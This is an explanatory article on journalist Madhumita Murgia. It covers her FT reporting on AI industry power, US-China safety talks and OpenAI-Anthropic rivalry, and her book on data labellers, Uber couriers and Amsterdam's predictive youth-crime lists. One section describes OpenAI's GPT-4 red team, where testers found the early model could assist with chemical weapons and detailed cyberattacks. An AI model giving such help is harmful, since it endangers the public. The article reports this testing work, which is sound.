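# Madhumita Murgia, the Financial Times' first AI editor, and her book Code Dependent

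## The post of AI editor and her reporting on AI companies

Madhumita Murgia is a technology journalist at the Financial Times (FT), which made her its first artificial intelligence editor in February 2023. She also wrote *Code Dependent* (2024), a book about people whose lives AI systems have altered, and co-hosts the FT podcast Tech Tonic. According to *Madhumita Murgia*, a profile by her literary agency, Pew Literary, she grew up in Mumbai, studied biology at Oxford and worked there with a team developing an AIDS vaccine, then took a master's degree in science journalism at New York University. In *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*, an interview with Hiten Patel, she said that her background was in biology and immunology and that she wrote about science and health before moving to technology at Wired. After Wired UK, she was technology editor of the Telegraph. She joined the FT in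 2016 and became its European technology correspondent.

The FT created the post about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Tobitt (2023) noted in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech* that Google and Microsoft's Bing had both announced plans for AI in search within the previous week. Roula Khalaf, the FT's editor, explained the decision by calling AI a "transformative, cross-cutting technology that requires a singular focus". In other words, AI was about to affect every reporter's beat, and the paper needed someone who knew enough about it to help them.

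As AI editor, Murgia was the paper's lead correspondent on the business, policy and science of AI rather than the head of a department. She still reported to the technology desk and, alongside the technology news editor, Murad Ahmed, advised other reporters, especially those in San Francisco. In the FT's announcement, on which InPublishing's *Financial Times appoints Madhumita Murgia* is based, she called the remit global. *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor* (Roush, 2023) excerpts an interview in which she explained this to Sarah Scire of Nieman Journalism Lab. Colleagues who covered media and education had already come to her with AI stories, and she hoped to connect what bureaus in different countries were seeing. She also said she was particularly interested in how AI affects daily life, an interest that led to the book. In her reporting on companies, she kept returning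 to the narrower question of who has the means to build these systems and who is in a position to check them.

She won Science and Technology Journalist of the Year at the 2024 UK Press Awards for her stories on generative AI and its effect on business. She is no longer AI editor, though some biographies, such as SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*, give her that title. On 17 November 2026, *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor* (Roush, 2026) reported that she would oversee the FT's technology and AI news coverage worldwide. That role is closer to the one Ahmed had in 2023 than to the one Murgia started with.

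### Who builds the largest models

In her first big argument as AI editor, in March 2023, Murgia wrote that the excitement over chatbots had drawn attention away from a shift in power. Today in the Markets carries the full text, *Risk of ‘industrial capture’ looms over AI revolution*. AI experts use "industrial capture" to mean private companies' hold on the people, money and computers that AI research needs. Her evidence came mostly from a *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two colleagues. The paper reported that companies' share of the biggest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

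That figure covers only the largest models of each year, not all AI research. Ahmed and colleagues counted how many of those models came from companies. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* explains that they used size because it is a useful proxy for what a large model can do. Size is also what money buys most directly, so a count of the largest models will favour whoever has the most computers. The same researchers made other counts, and the results differ a good deal.

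| What Ahmed and colleagues counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Companies' share of leading results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Share of AI PhDs who went to work for companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Share of papers at ten top conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

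In 2020, more than six in ten of those conference papers had no company author. Universities were still doing a great deal of AI research, but they had mostly stopped building the biggest systems or setting the records. The PhD figure also looks less unusual beside those for other fields. Ahmed and colleagues describe the rise as similar to that in engineering, while life-science companies recruited between 30% and 40% of their field's PhDs over the same period. "Capture" seems a fair word for large language models but too strong for the discipline as a whole.

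Murgia's article also compares AI funding of $1.5bn from US government agencies in 2021, and a planned €1bn from the European Commission, with more than $340bn from the private sector. The US figure excludes defence, a large omission because the American military has long paid for computing research, but no plausible defence budget for AI would close the gap. Ahmed and colleagues note that Google spent roughly $1.5bn on DeepMind alone in 2019, about the same as the US agencies' total for 2021.

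Murgia concluded that researchers who cannot build a model like GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released that March, also cannot easily examine one for biases and other faults. Ahmed told her that many of the academics he had spoken to had dropped lines of research because they could not compete. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a former member of Google's Ethical AI team, complained that there was little appetite for specialised work on subjects like biodiversity or farming. Murgia gave no company's side of the argument, apart from OpenAI's stated reason for taking $1bn from Microsoft, which was the cost of computing and talent. One argument on the companies' side is that the biggest models are very expensive, and it is not obvious that taxpayers would have paid for them.

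She reported that her sources disagreed about the remedy. Ahmed wanted governments to build data centres for academics only. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, thought this would give even more power to the companies that own cloud infrastructure. The American version of Ahmed's idea was a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. Its planners asked for $2.6bn over six years, or about $430m a year, which is less than a third of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. Ahmed and colleagues supported the plan but called the sum modest.

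In July 2023 Murgia approached the same subject through the careers of eight researchers. "Attention Is All You Need", which they wrote at Google in 2017, introduced the Transformer, the neural network design on which ChatGPT and its rivals depend. By the time of her article, all eight had left Google or were about to. Aidan Gomez had co-founded Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Noam Shazeer had co-founded Character.ai, and Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had helped to found Adept. In March, Hanna had named Character.ai and Adept among the handful of start-ups taking most of the investment in generative AI. The story complicates the idea of capture a little, since Google published the design and then lost the people who created it. But they went to other companies that needed the same enormous sums, and Shazeer was back at Google in 2024.

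### Fifty outsiders and GPT-4

Outsiders who cannot build such models can still test them when a company lets them in. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, usually before release, to test it. OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to red-team GPT-4 over six months. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them that April and named fourteen. The article gave readers an unusually close look at how a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) had checked its product.

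The work was small in scale, with each expert spending between 10 and 40 hours on it. Most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. She gave no total, but if those terms held for all fifty, they worked between 500 and 2,000 hours, which is at most roughly one person's working year, and OpenAI paid them no more than about $200,000.

The testers examined falsehoods, manipulation, plagiarism, financial crime, cyberattacks and military uses. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, found that the early model could help a user towards a chemical weapon, and OpenAI used the finding to keep such answers out of the public version. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who looked at attacks on military computer systems, had not expected the model's instructions to be so detailed. She and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer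 over the following months, and OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4 to refuse such malicious requests. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, tried hard to make the model recommend conversion therapy to him, but it pushed back, even when he posed as a religious person from the American South.

Other faults remained. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions. It also invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still show bias. Gollo was the only African tester, and ten of the fourteen people on Murgia's list worked wholly or partly in the United States, so the team may well have caught American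 problems more reliably than Kenyan or Iranian ones.

Kahn's account is stronger evidence that red teaming worked than OpenAI's assurances, because she used the model at different stages and could compare them. But OpenAI chose and paid the testers, and none of them could say how the model would behave with millions of users. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 would assist with crimes, made that last point. She wanted a public register of incidents involving large language models, like the registers for consumer fraud. Sara Kingsley, a labour economist, wanted companies to print the risks on something like a nutrition label.

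The article covers two long-running worries about AI. The problems Pakzad and Gollo found would become present-day harms, the usual name for damage done by AI systems already in use, such as wrongful profiling or underpayment. Another tester, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety and is best known for his concern with existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. But he warned Murgia about a more immediate danger. OpenAI had just begun to connect ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart through "plug-ins", so that it could book and order things, and Hendrycks feared that people would no longer be involved in what it did. He imagined a chatbot with access to somebody's bank account. Companies have since gone much further, with agents that carry out long tasks across other people's software,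 and his warning has probably held up better than any other in the article.

In May 2026 Scott Singer, who works on China and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that tests for the most extreme risks were at an early stage and mostly lacked common standards in both the United States and China. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposed that the two governments discuss, among other things, how best to organise a red team.

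### The Geneva talks

In January 2024 the FT revealed that American AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023 to discuss the technology's dangers. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises the FT's report, scientists and policy specialists from the companies met people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. They discussed risks, more investment in safety research and, as the final aim, a scientific path to building more advanced AI safely. An anonymous participant said the organisers had briefed the White House and the British and Chinese governments beforehand. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation body, convened the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

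Reports differ on who attended. Il Sole 24 Ore and DailyAI, both working from the FT's story, name OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. One later listing of the story names Inflection, a Californian start-up, instead of Anthropic. The FT may have corrected its text after the first reports appeared, or the listing may be wrong. Anthropic probably attended, but this is not certain. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

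The absence of ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which were building China's large models, matters more. One source told the FT that nobody could set international standards for safe AI without agreement among "this group of actors", and that others would follow if they agreed. But the group had commercial labs on one side and mainly state-backed Chinese academics on the other. The Chinese participants could carry messages to their government, which may have been the purpose, but they could not make promises for the companies that would have to change their behaviour. Everything known about what the meetings achieved comes from participants. When the FT asked the Chinese embassy in London, it said only that China supported discussion of AI governance.

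American and Chinese officials then held their own meeting on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) traces it to a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous November. Officials knew about the earlier private meetings, also held in Geneva, but that is weak evidence that those meetings led to the official one. The official meeting went badly. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports. Later that year Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that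 the two countries had reached, and adds that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the subject themselves in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave details of the plan on 10 November, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Each country would alert the other directly to serious incidents, and they would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The people in Geneva had wanted to discuss similar things in 2023.

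The Shenzhen meeting showed how little common ground there is. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of them.

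Unofficial talks have lasted better than official ones. In the summer of 2026, experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, which was represented at the 2023 meetings, were still holding a long-standing dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

### The rivalry of 2026

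By September 2026 Murgia was more concerned with whether American companies could cooperate with each other than with whether they could talk to China. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) argued that the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic had produced something like a race towards ever more powerful models. The split dates back to 2021, when people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic.

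The quarrel is probably not the main cause of the race, though two companies with a shared history, each watching the other's releases, do have a strong reason not to be the one that slows down. The figures she had reported in March 2023 suggest a more ordinary explanation, that a few firms had raised very large sums to build very large models and each had to show investors that its own was ahead. Google is racing too, and it had no part in the original falling-out. If this explanation is right, a reconciliation between OpenAI and Anthropic would be welcome but would not slow the race much unless something also changed for their competitors, including the Chinese companies that were missing from the table in Geneva.

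## Code Dependent on the people who work for AI systems

*Code Dependent* came out in Britain in March 2024 and in the United States that June. Murgia reported from outside Silicon Valley, following people whose lives AI had already changed, from data workers in Nairobi to a doctor in rural India. Each of the ten chapters covers one part of life, such as livelihood, health, freedom or bosses, according to Scroll.in's review. One is about women harassed with deepfakes, which are fake images or videos made with AI. Another describes how the Chinese state uses facial recognition and other surveillance against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In Intelligence Squared's *The Long Shadow of AI, with Madhumita Murgia* (2024), she said she kept finding that the benefits of AI often go to people who already have advantages, while the harm falls mostly on minorities, migrants and the poor.

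That pattern partly reflects whom she chose to interview. Data workers and food couriers mostly have little money, so any harm she found among them would fall mostly on poor people. Her samples were also small. She interviewed dozens of data workers over two years and about a dozen gig workers in four countries, whom she calls "a drop in the ocean". Still, there is good reason to expect a similar pattern more widely. Poor people deal more often with welfare offices and the police, and have fewer other jobs to go to, so they come across more of these systems and find it harder to refuse them.

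### The data-broker investigation

According to Open Magazine's *A Manifesto for AI Users*, Murgia describes her younger self as an "inveterate techno-optimist". She told Hendrix (2024), in *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World*, that Wired had looked at new technology through rose-coloured spectacles and that she was inclined to do the same.

Her doubts go back to 2014, when she was a young editor at Wired UK and wondered who was behind the advertisements that followed her around the internet. She investigated data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information. *My Identity For Sale*, which she wrote under the name Venkataramanan, explains how one of them, Eyeota, built a profile of her. When she visited one of its partner websites, Eyeota put a cookie, a small identifying file, on her browser. It could attach up to a thousand attributes to that cookie, such as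 her sex, her type of job and whether she had children. It then added data from Experian, which sorts people into 66 lifestyle types by postcode.

The description of her type was 16 pages long. The combined profile had her age group and industry right, and included guesses that she would buy flights within 14 days and that she took taxis rather than buses home at night. She found it precise and accurate, though a few of its statements, such as that she preferred working in a team, would fit many people. Eyeota never learned her name, but researchers at MIT had shown that leaving out names gives people little protection. They studied 15 months of location records from 1.5 million mobile phone users and could single out 95% of them using only four approximate places and times.

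The article wrongly says that zip code, age and sex are enough to identify about 87% of Americans. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard computer scientist who calculated the figure, used full date of birth. Zip code, sex and age in years would identify very few people.

The article also contains an early example of the book's theme. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal tested how the bank Capital One chose which credit cards to show new visitors to its website. A graduate who worked in management and owned his home saw one premium card, while a young mother from a small town saw some of the bank's least generous ones. Both assumed they were seeing everything on offer.

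Murgia ended the piece by saying that she was giving up her right to free choice as well as her anonymity, so her optimism was already fading ten years before the book. She told Publishers Weekly that this was when she first saw how close such data could come to predicting a person's behavior. By 2024 she called herself a realist and said she had not become a pessimist.

### What data labellers do and what they earn

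The book opens in Nairobi with data labelling, the paid work of tagging images, text or video so that companies can train AI systems on them. The BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars* describes the day of Brenda, a labeller and 26-year-old single mother. She took a bus from Kibera, a huge slum, to an office where more than 1,000 people worked for Samasource, now called Sama. She prepared training data there in an eight-hour shift. For self-driving cars, this meant tracing the exact outline of every car, sign and number plate in a picture.

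A model needs labelled outlines because a photograph reaches a computer as a grid of colour values that don't mark where a pedestrian ends and the road begins. During training, the model predicts the outlines, and software compares each prediction with the labeller's version and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After enough examples, the model can find a car in a picture that nobody has labelled. A careless outline adjusts the model towards the wrong answer, so employers check the work and send some of it back.

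In *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms*, an extract from the book, Murgia writes that without data labellers the algorithms behind self-driving cars "remain blind". That is a fair description of systems trained on labelled pictures. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and people later rate answers or mark offensive passages. Some of the labellers in her account did this kind of work for ChatGPT.

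Murgia visited workers in Nairobi, Sofia and Buenos Aires, and was surprised to find that people who had been cleaners, builders or unemployed now had office work with sick pay. In Nairobi and Sofia, they told her they could pay for their children's schooling and their parents' medical care. She did not think it was enough to call the pay terrible. But many workers had signed agreements that stopped them from telling their families, or even a lawyer, which company they were working for, and some did not know themselves. The workers had no say in the work and no prospect of sharing in the money AI was making.

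Murgia has given two figures for pay in interviews. She mentioned $2 an hour to Intelligence Squared, as the wage that critics complain about, and $4 an hour to Hendrix. The best documented figures for Nairobi are lower than either. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, reported that Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings (about $238) in August 2025, or roughly $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. Some staff will have earned more. One of Sama's content moderators says he earned about $2.20 an hour, close to the $2 figure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of his case, *Kenya*. Iyer (2024), in *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour*, calls the $4 figure a "local equivalent". It may come from adjusting for prices, which are perhaps a third as high in Kenya as in the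 United States, so that $1.40 there buys about as much as $4 would in the United States.

Sama's pay was acceptable by local standards, but not good. Boing Boing's *Kenyans from "the toughest neighborhood on earth" trace pixels all day* (2018) put it at $9 a day, when informal work in the area paid about $2. Murgia told Hendrix that labellers got the local minimum wage, but Fairwork found that Sama paid more than that. Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* reported Sama's claim that it paid its staff living wages. Fairwork disagreed, because the company's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. Several workers told Fairwork's researchers that they were living hand to mouth or borrowing.

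Fairwork's findings weaken the claim that this was steady work. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years. Between contracts it put people "on the bench", where they waited unpaid, hoping to be rehired. Workers also described unpaid overtime, though Sama changed its policy when Fairwork raised the matter. Fairwork gave the company 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama refused Fairwork access to its sites and would not allow a survey of all staff, so Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers, found mostly through unions, researchers and social media. That sample may over-represent discontented workers, but Sama could have corrected this by giving the researchers access.

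Murgia's happier stories and Fairwork's unhappy ones can both be true. A job that pays for a child's school this term is an improvement on casual building work, even if it disappears next term. Such a job could also attract people who had other choices. In BehanBox's *Data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026), a former Sama labeller called Joan says she was a trained business administrator with a job in a school. She left because her sister had told her about the friendly open-plan office and the self-driving cars.

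### Would higher pay distort the local economy?

The outsourcing companies told Murgia that they could not pay people in Kibera far more than their neighbours without pushing up local prices. Samasource was already making this argument in 2018. Murgia replied that she was not sure it was true, and that labellers are part of a chain that ends in products worth billions of dollars. A lawyer in Kenya compared the labellers to factory workers who do not know that the shoes they make will sell for $3,000.

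This reply is about fairness and leaves the economic claim largely unanswered, but that claim does not look strong. Sama had a little over 3,000 workers in Kenya, far too few to move prices across a city of several million, though a large pay rise might affect rents in a few streets. Joan's career suggests a more serious distortion, in which labelling companies outbid schools and clinics for educated staff. Even that is only an argument against paying American wages in Nairobi, and companies could pay a Kenyan living wage without going that high.

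A better explanation for the low pay is competition. Murgia notes that labelling companies try to undercut each other and that their clients can choose among many countries. A company that doubled its wages on its own might lose its contracts. If so, the big AI companies are the ones that could raise pay, by writing a wage floor into their contracts with every supplier. Fairwork now runs a certification scheme that encourages them to do this.

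Workers have little power to force change themselves. Sama adopted a policy in favour of free association but never recognised an independent union. Kenyan labellers have set up their own association, which had 800 members within a few months. Most keep their membership secret for fear of reprisals, the association's representative says in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*.

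### Sama and Meta in the Kenyan courts

The lawsuits that made Sama notorious concern content moderation, a different job from labelling. By 2019, workers in its Nairobi office were also reviewing posts for Meta, Facebook's owner, and deciding which to take down. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator whose work included watching videos of beheadings, sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, poor psychological support and union-busting. Sama called his allegations inaccurate.

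In January 2023 Criddle and Murgia (2023) reported in the FT that the moderation hub was closing and about 200 jobs would be lost. That March, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, explains that they also accuse Meta of telling its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta's main defence in both cases was that it had no base in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The judges were not persuaded, with one noting that Meta earns advertising revenue in the country and another holding that it was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Mediation failed later in 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go ahead. Musambi (2024), in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, put the moderators' claim at $1.6bn.

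Very little has happened in court since then. The labour court postponed a ruling in the moderators' case again in February 2026, according to Tech-ish. The dispute was still open on 17 November, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that a Kenyan human rights group, The Oversight Lab, was calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6bn shillings, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni). In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. That case was due back in the High Court on 12 November, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs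 so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side.

Meanwhile, Sama has collapsed. In April 2026 Meta ended its remaining contract, for data labelling, and Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was about a third of its Kenyan workforce. On 9 November Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blames the lawsuits, but losing such a large client probably contributed.

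The liquidation makes the "true employer" question much more important. If the courts decide that only Sama employed the moderators, those who win will have to claim alongside its other creditors, whereas Meta could pay them if it was also their employer.

Murgia also wrote that labellers were training their own replacements, and that none of the dozens she met realised it. Many of the jobs in Nairobi have gone, but the known reasons are the loss of a client and legal costs, not automation.

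### The courier who checked Uber's arithmetic

Labellers help build AI systems, while couriers often work under algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pay, rate or dismiss workers. Murgia's main example is Armin Samii, a computer scientist in Pittsburgh who had lost his job in the pandemic and was delivering for Uber Eats by bicycle. One delivery in 2020 took him about four miles, up one of the city's steepest hills, but Uber paid him for only one mile. Salon (2020) reported that he argued with the company until someone there admitted on a recorded call that there was a bug and paid him the missing $4.

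Samii wondered how many other couriers this had happened to. Couriers could not easily check, because Uber generally hid the exact delivery address after a trip. On 12 August 2020 he spent 16 hours writing a browser extension called UberCheats, which he put online for free at midnight. Murgia (2024) explains in *The delivery rider who took on his faceless boss* that the extension extracted GPS coordinates from a courier's receipts, calculated the distance travelled and compared it with the distance Uber had listed.

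The coordinates for Samii's own delivery give a distance of about four miles, but the receipt lists only one. Uber's $4 comes to about $1.33 for each of the three missing miles. A small gap would prove little, since couriers take different routes, but route choice cannot reasonably explain a difference this large.

The first results suggested that Uber had underpaid couriers for 25% to 30% of trips, by an average of about 2.5 miles. By the end, couriers had logged about 6,000 trips, and 17% of them, or roughly 1,000, appeared to be underpaid. The early figure was probably higher because the first couriers to install the tool already suspected a problem. Even the 17% can't be taken as the rate for Uber Eats as a whole, since couriers chose whether to use the tool. At Samii's rate and the early average, the missing pay on the roughly 1,000 underpaid trips would come to only about $3,400. Samii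 cared less about his own few dollars than about the thousands of other people who might be losing money, and only Uber had the records needed to count them.

Uber had already admitted in 2017 that it had underpaid drivers in New York for two years, and promised them about $900 each, according to VICE's *Uber Shuts Down App That Told Drivers If Uber Underpaid Them*. This time it complained to Google that the name UberCheats infringed its trademark, and Google removed the extension from its store. Samii called the complaint false. Uber argued that people might mistake UberCheats for one of its own products, which is hard to take seriously given the name. When the FT asked for a comment, a spokesperson said that the app uses real-time information to offer couriers the best price, which does not address whether Uber had measured the distances correctly.

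UberCheats worked because part of a courier's pay depended on a number that someone else could check. Uber has since made such checks harder for drivers who carry passengers. The Markup's *Secretive algorithm will now determine Uber driver pay in many cities* (2022) describes how Uber replaced pay based on time and distance with offers set by an algorithm. An Ohio driver showed a trip for which the passenger paid $30. He got $14 and Uber took $13, or 43%, although the company has long put its average share at about 25%. Drivers can see that such a split is bad, but without a published formula they can't show that it was miscalculated.

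### What the law requires of algorithmic management

In Europe, workers first used data protection law. Alexandru Iftimie, an Uber driver in London who also appears in the book, received automated warnings accusing him of fraud and could not find out why. He joined a lawsuit in Amsterdam, and the court ordered Uber to hand over his personal data, including the information behind the accusation, but did not make the company explain how its fraud detection worked.

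The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, the main factors those systems use and how much each factor counts. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, including one about pay, and if they ask for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Countries must also presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

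These rules would have given Samii much of what he wanted, which was a reason for the one mile and a person obliged to review it. They do not set a rate per mile or forbid Uber from using an algorithm to set the price. The directive covers only platform work done in the EU. American couriers have no similar federal law, and the directive does not cover labellers in Nairobi, whose employers have also begun to manage them by software. In 2025 Sama introduced an automated system that sets daily targets from each team's average performance. If the target is simply the average, many workers in every team will miss it on any given day, however hard they all work.

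## Code Dependent on AI that predicts crime, pregnancy and illness

Armin Samii could catch Uber's mistake because the trip was over and he knew he had ridden four miles. *Code Dependent* also covers predictive risk systems, which use records to estimate how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as commit a crime. Someone given a wrong score has no completed event like Samii's trip to check it against.

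### How records become a score

Developers build such a system from old records of people whose later lives they know. They look for entries that were more common among those who later became, say, robbery suspects. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each kind of entry a weight, adds up a person's weights and turns the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

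Suppose, with invented weights, that everybody starts at −5. An arrest adds 1, each police report about the family's address adds 0.5, and a friend who is a suspect adds 0.7. A boy with one arrest, two reports and one such friend totals −2.3, which the formula turns into a risk of about 9%. Without the two reports, his risk would be under 4%. The reports more than double it even if he was only a witness at home or the victim.

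The Dutch police built a tool of this kind, ProKid, with Radboud University. In *Identifying potential offenders on the basis of police records*, Wientjes, Delsing and colleagues (2017) derived ProKid's weights from the police records of 31,769 adolescents and tested them on nearly 40,000 young people in the Amsterdam region. For violent offences, the tool scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy. This means if you pick one young person who later became a suspect and one who didn't, the first will have the higher score about 83% of the time.

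That is good by the standards of the field, but it does not mean that 83% of the people it flags will offend. Take 10,000 young people, of whom 100 will commit a robbery, and a tool with that accuracy. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, two possible cut-offs give roughly these results:

| | Lower cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Future robbers flagged, out of 100 | 75 | 16 |
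| Other young people flagged, out of 9,900 | 2,475 | 99 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 97% | 86% |

Most flags are wrong because innocent people outnumber robbers 99 to 1. A stricter cut-off flags fewer innocent people but misses most of the robbers. Whether this matters depends on what happens to people after they are flagged, which varies widely across the cases in the book.

### Diana's sons and the two Amsterdam lists

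In the summer of 2016 Diana, a mother in Amsterdam, received a letter from the mayor's office. One of her sons, who had often been in trouble with the police, was on a list of violent young offenders. Her other son, who was 16, was on a list of teenagers who might become criminals. The NZ Herald, retelling the story from the book, quotes Diana as saying that this "messed his life up", referring to the 16-year-old.

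The offenders' list, the Top600, dates from 2011 and covers people with a record of crimes such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. The other, the Top400, began in late 2015 for people aged 12 to 23 who the city feared would go on to commit similar crimes. Everyone on either list gets a coordinator, who draws up a plan with the police, youth services and others. The plan can include help with debts or with finding a work placement, but also quick punishment. Under the Top400, coordinators could also ask street coaches to watch a boy and report back.

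Murgia told Intelligence Squared that Amsterdam had introduced an AI system to predict future criminals among children. That is only partly true. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022), a letter from Mayor Femke Halsema to the council, the city tried a version called ProKid+ once, in July 2016, and added 125 young people to the Top400 as a result. Each had also been arrested at least once, and staff checked every case by hand. The arrest requirement would have made wrong flags less common than in the table above, though probably still common.

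*Fighting for algorithmic justice*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, gives a different account, in which an algorithm selected young people for two years. Both accounts may be partly right, because people stay on the Top400 for at least two years, so those ProKid+ picked in one month would still have been there in 2018. They were also a large part of the list, which never filled its 400 places and had only 222 people in 2019. The date of Diana's letter suggests that her 16-year-old was one of the 125.

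The city selected everyone else on the Top400 by counting arrests and signs of concern. The Algorithm Register's *Person-centred approach*, an official Dutch description last changed in September 2025, explains that analysts add up arrests over a set period and check for at least three signs of concern, such as truancy, domestic violence or a first arrest between the ages of 12 and 14. The process does not use machine learning. Halsema wrote that a young person needed two arrests, at least one of them for a serious crime. The register's arrest requirement is broader and can be met by one arrest for a serious crime or two for lesser ones.

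Murgia writes that even the architects of such systems could not fully explain them. That is an odd claim about logistic regression, whose weights fit on a sheet of paper, and much of the secrecy in Amsterdam was deliberate. PILP's *Top400* (2022), a critical report by a Dutch public-interest litigation project, draws on more than 4,000 pages of city documents. One briefing told staff not to name ProKid or mention the likelihood of an offence to the parents of the 125. Halsema maintained that families had been told in letters and meetings why their children were listed. She also said that ProKid+ was dropped because it was difficult to explain.

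Diana's main complaint was that the city had shut her out. She did not know why her sons were on the lists, and the officials who came to her home made her feel that she had failed as a mother. Eventually she wrote to the mayor, and the city gave her a counsellor who worked with her. She found this useful and now thinks the approach is not all bad. A more accurate algorithm would not have addressed her main complaint, and the counsellor could have helped her without any algorithm.

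### Did being listed push boys into crime?

*'Neither artificial, nor intelligent'* in ThePrint reports Murgia's most serious claim about Amsterdam, that ProKid led children to commit more crimes. She describes police officers calling out boys' names in the street, and drug gangs recruiting boys because they were already in trouble. Damien Sardjoe, whom the police put on the Top600 at 14 after two arrests for street robbery, gave a similar account to the Taipei Times (2021). He remembered thinking that since people already saw him as a criminal, he might as well behave like one. He said his brother went on the Top400 before committing any crime and later got involved in stealing scooters.

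These accounts are believable, but boys on such a list were more likely than most to get into trouble anyway. Measuring the list's effect requires comparing them with similar people who weren't on it. Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues made that comparison for the Dutch justice ministry in *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme* (2023). They took 516 people who joined the Top600 between 2012 and 2015 and looked for matches among 709 others who had narrowly missed the list or never started the programme.

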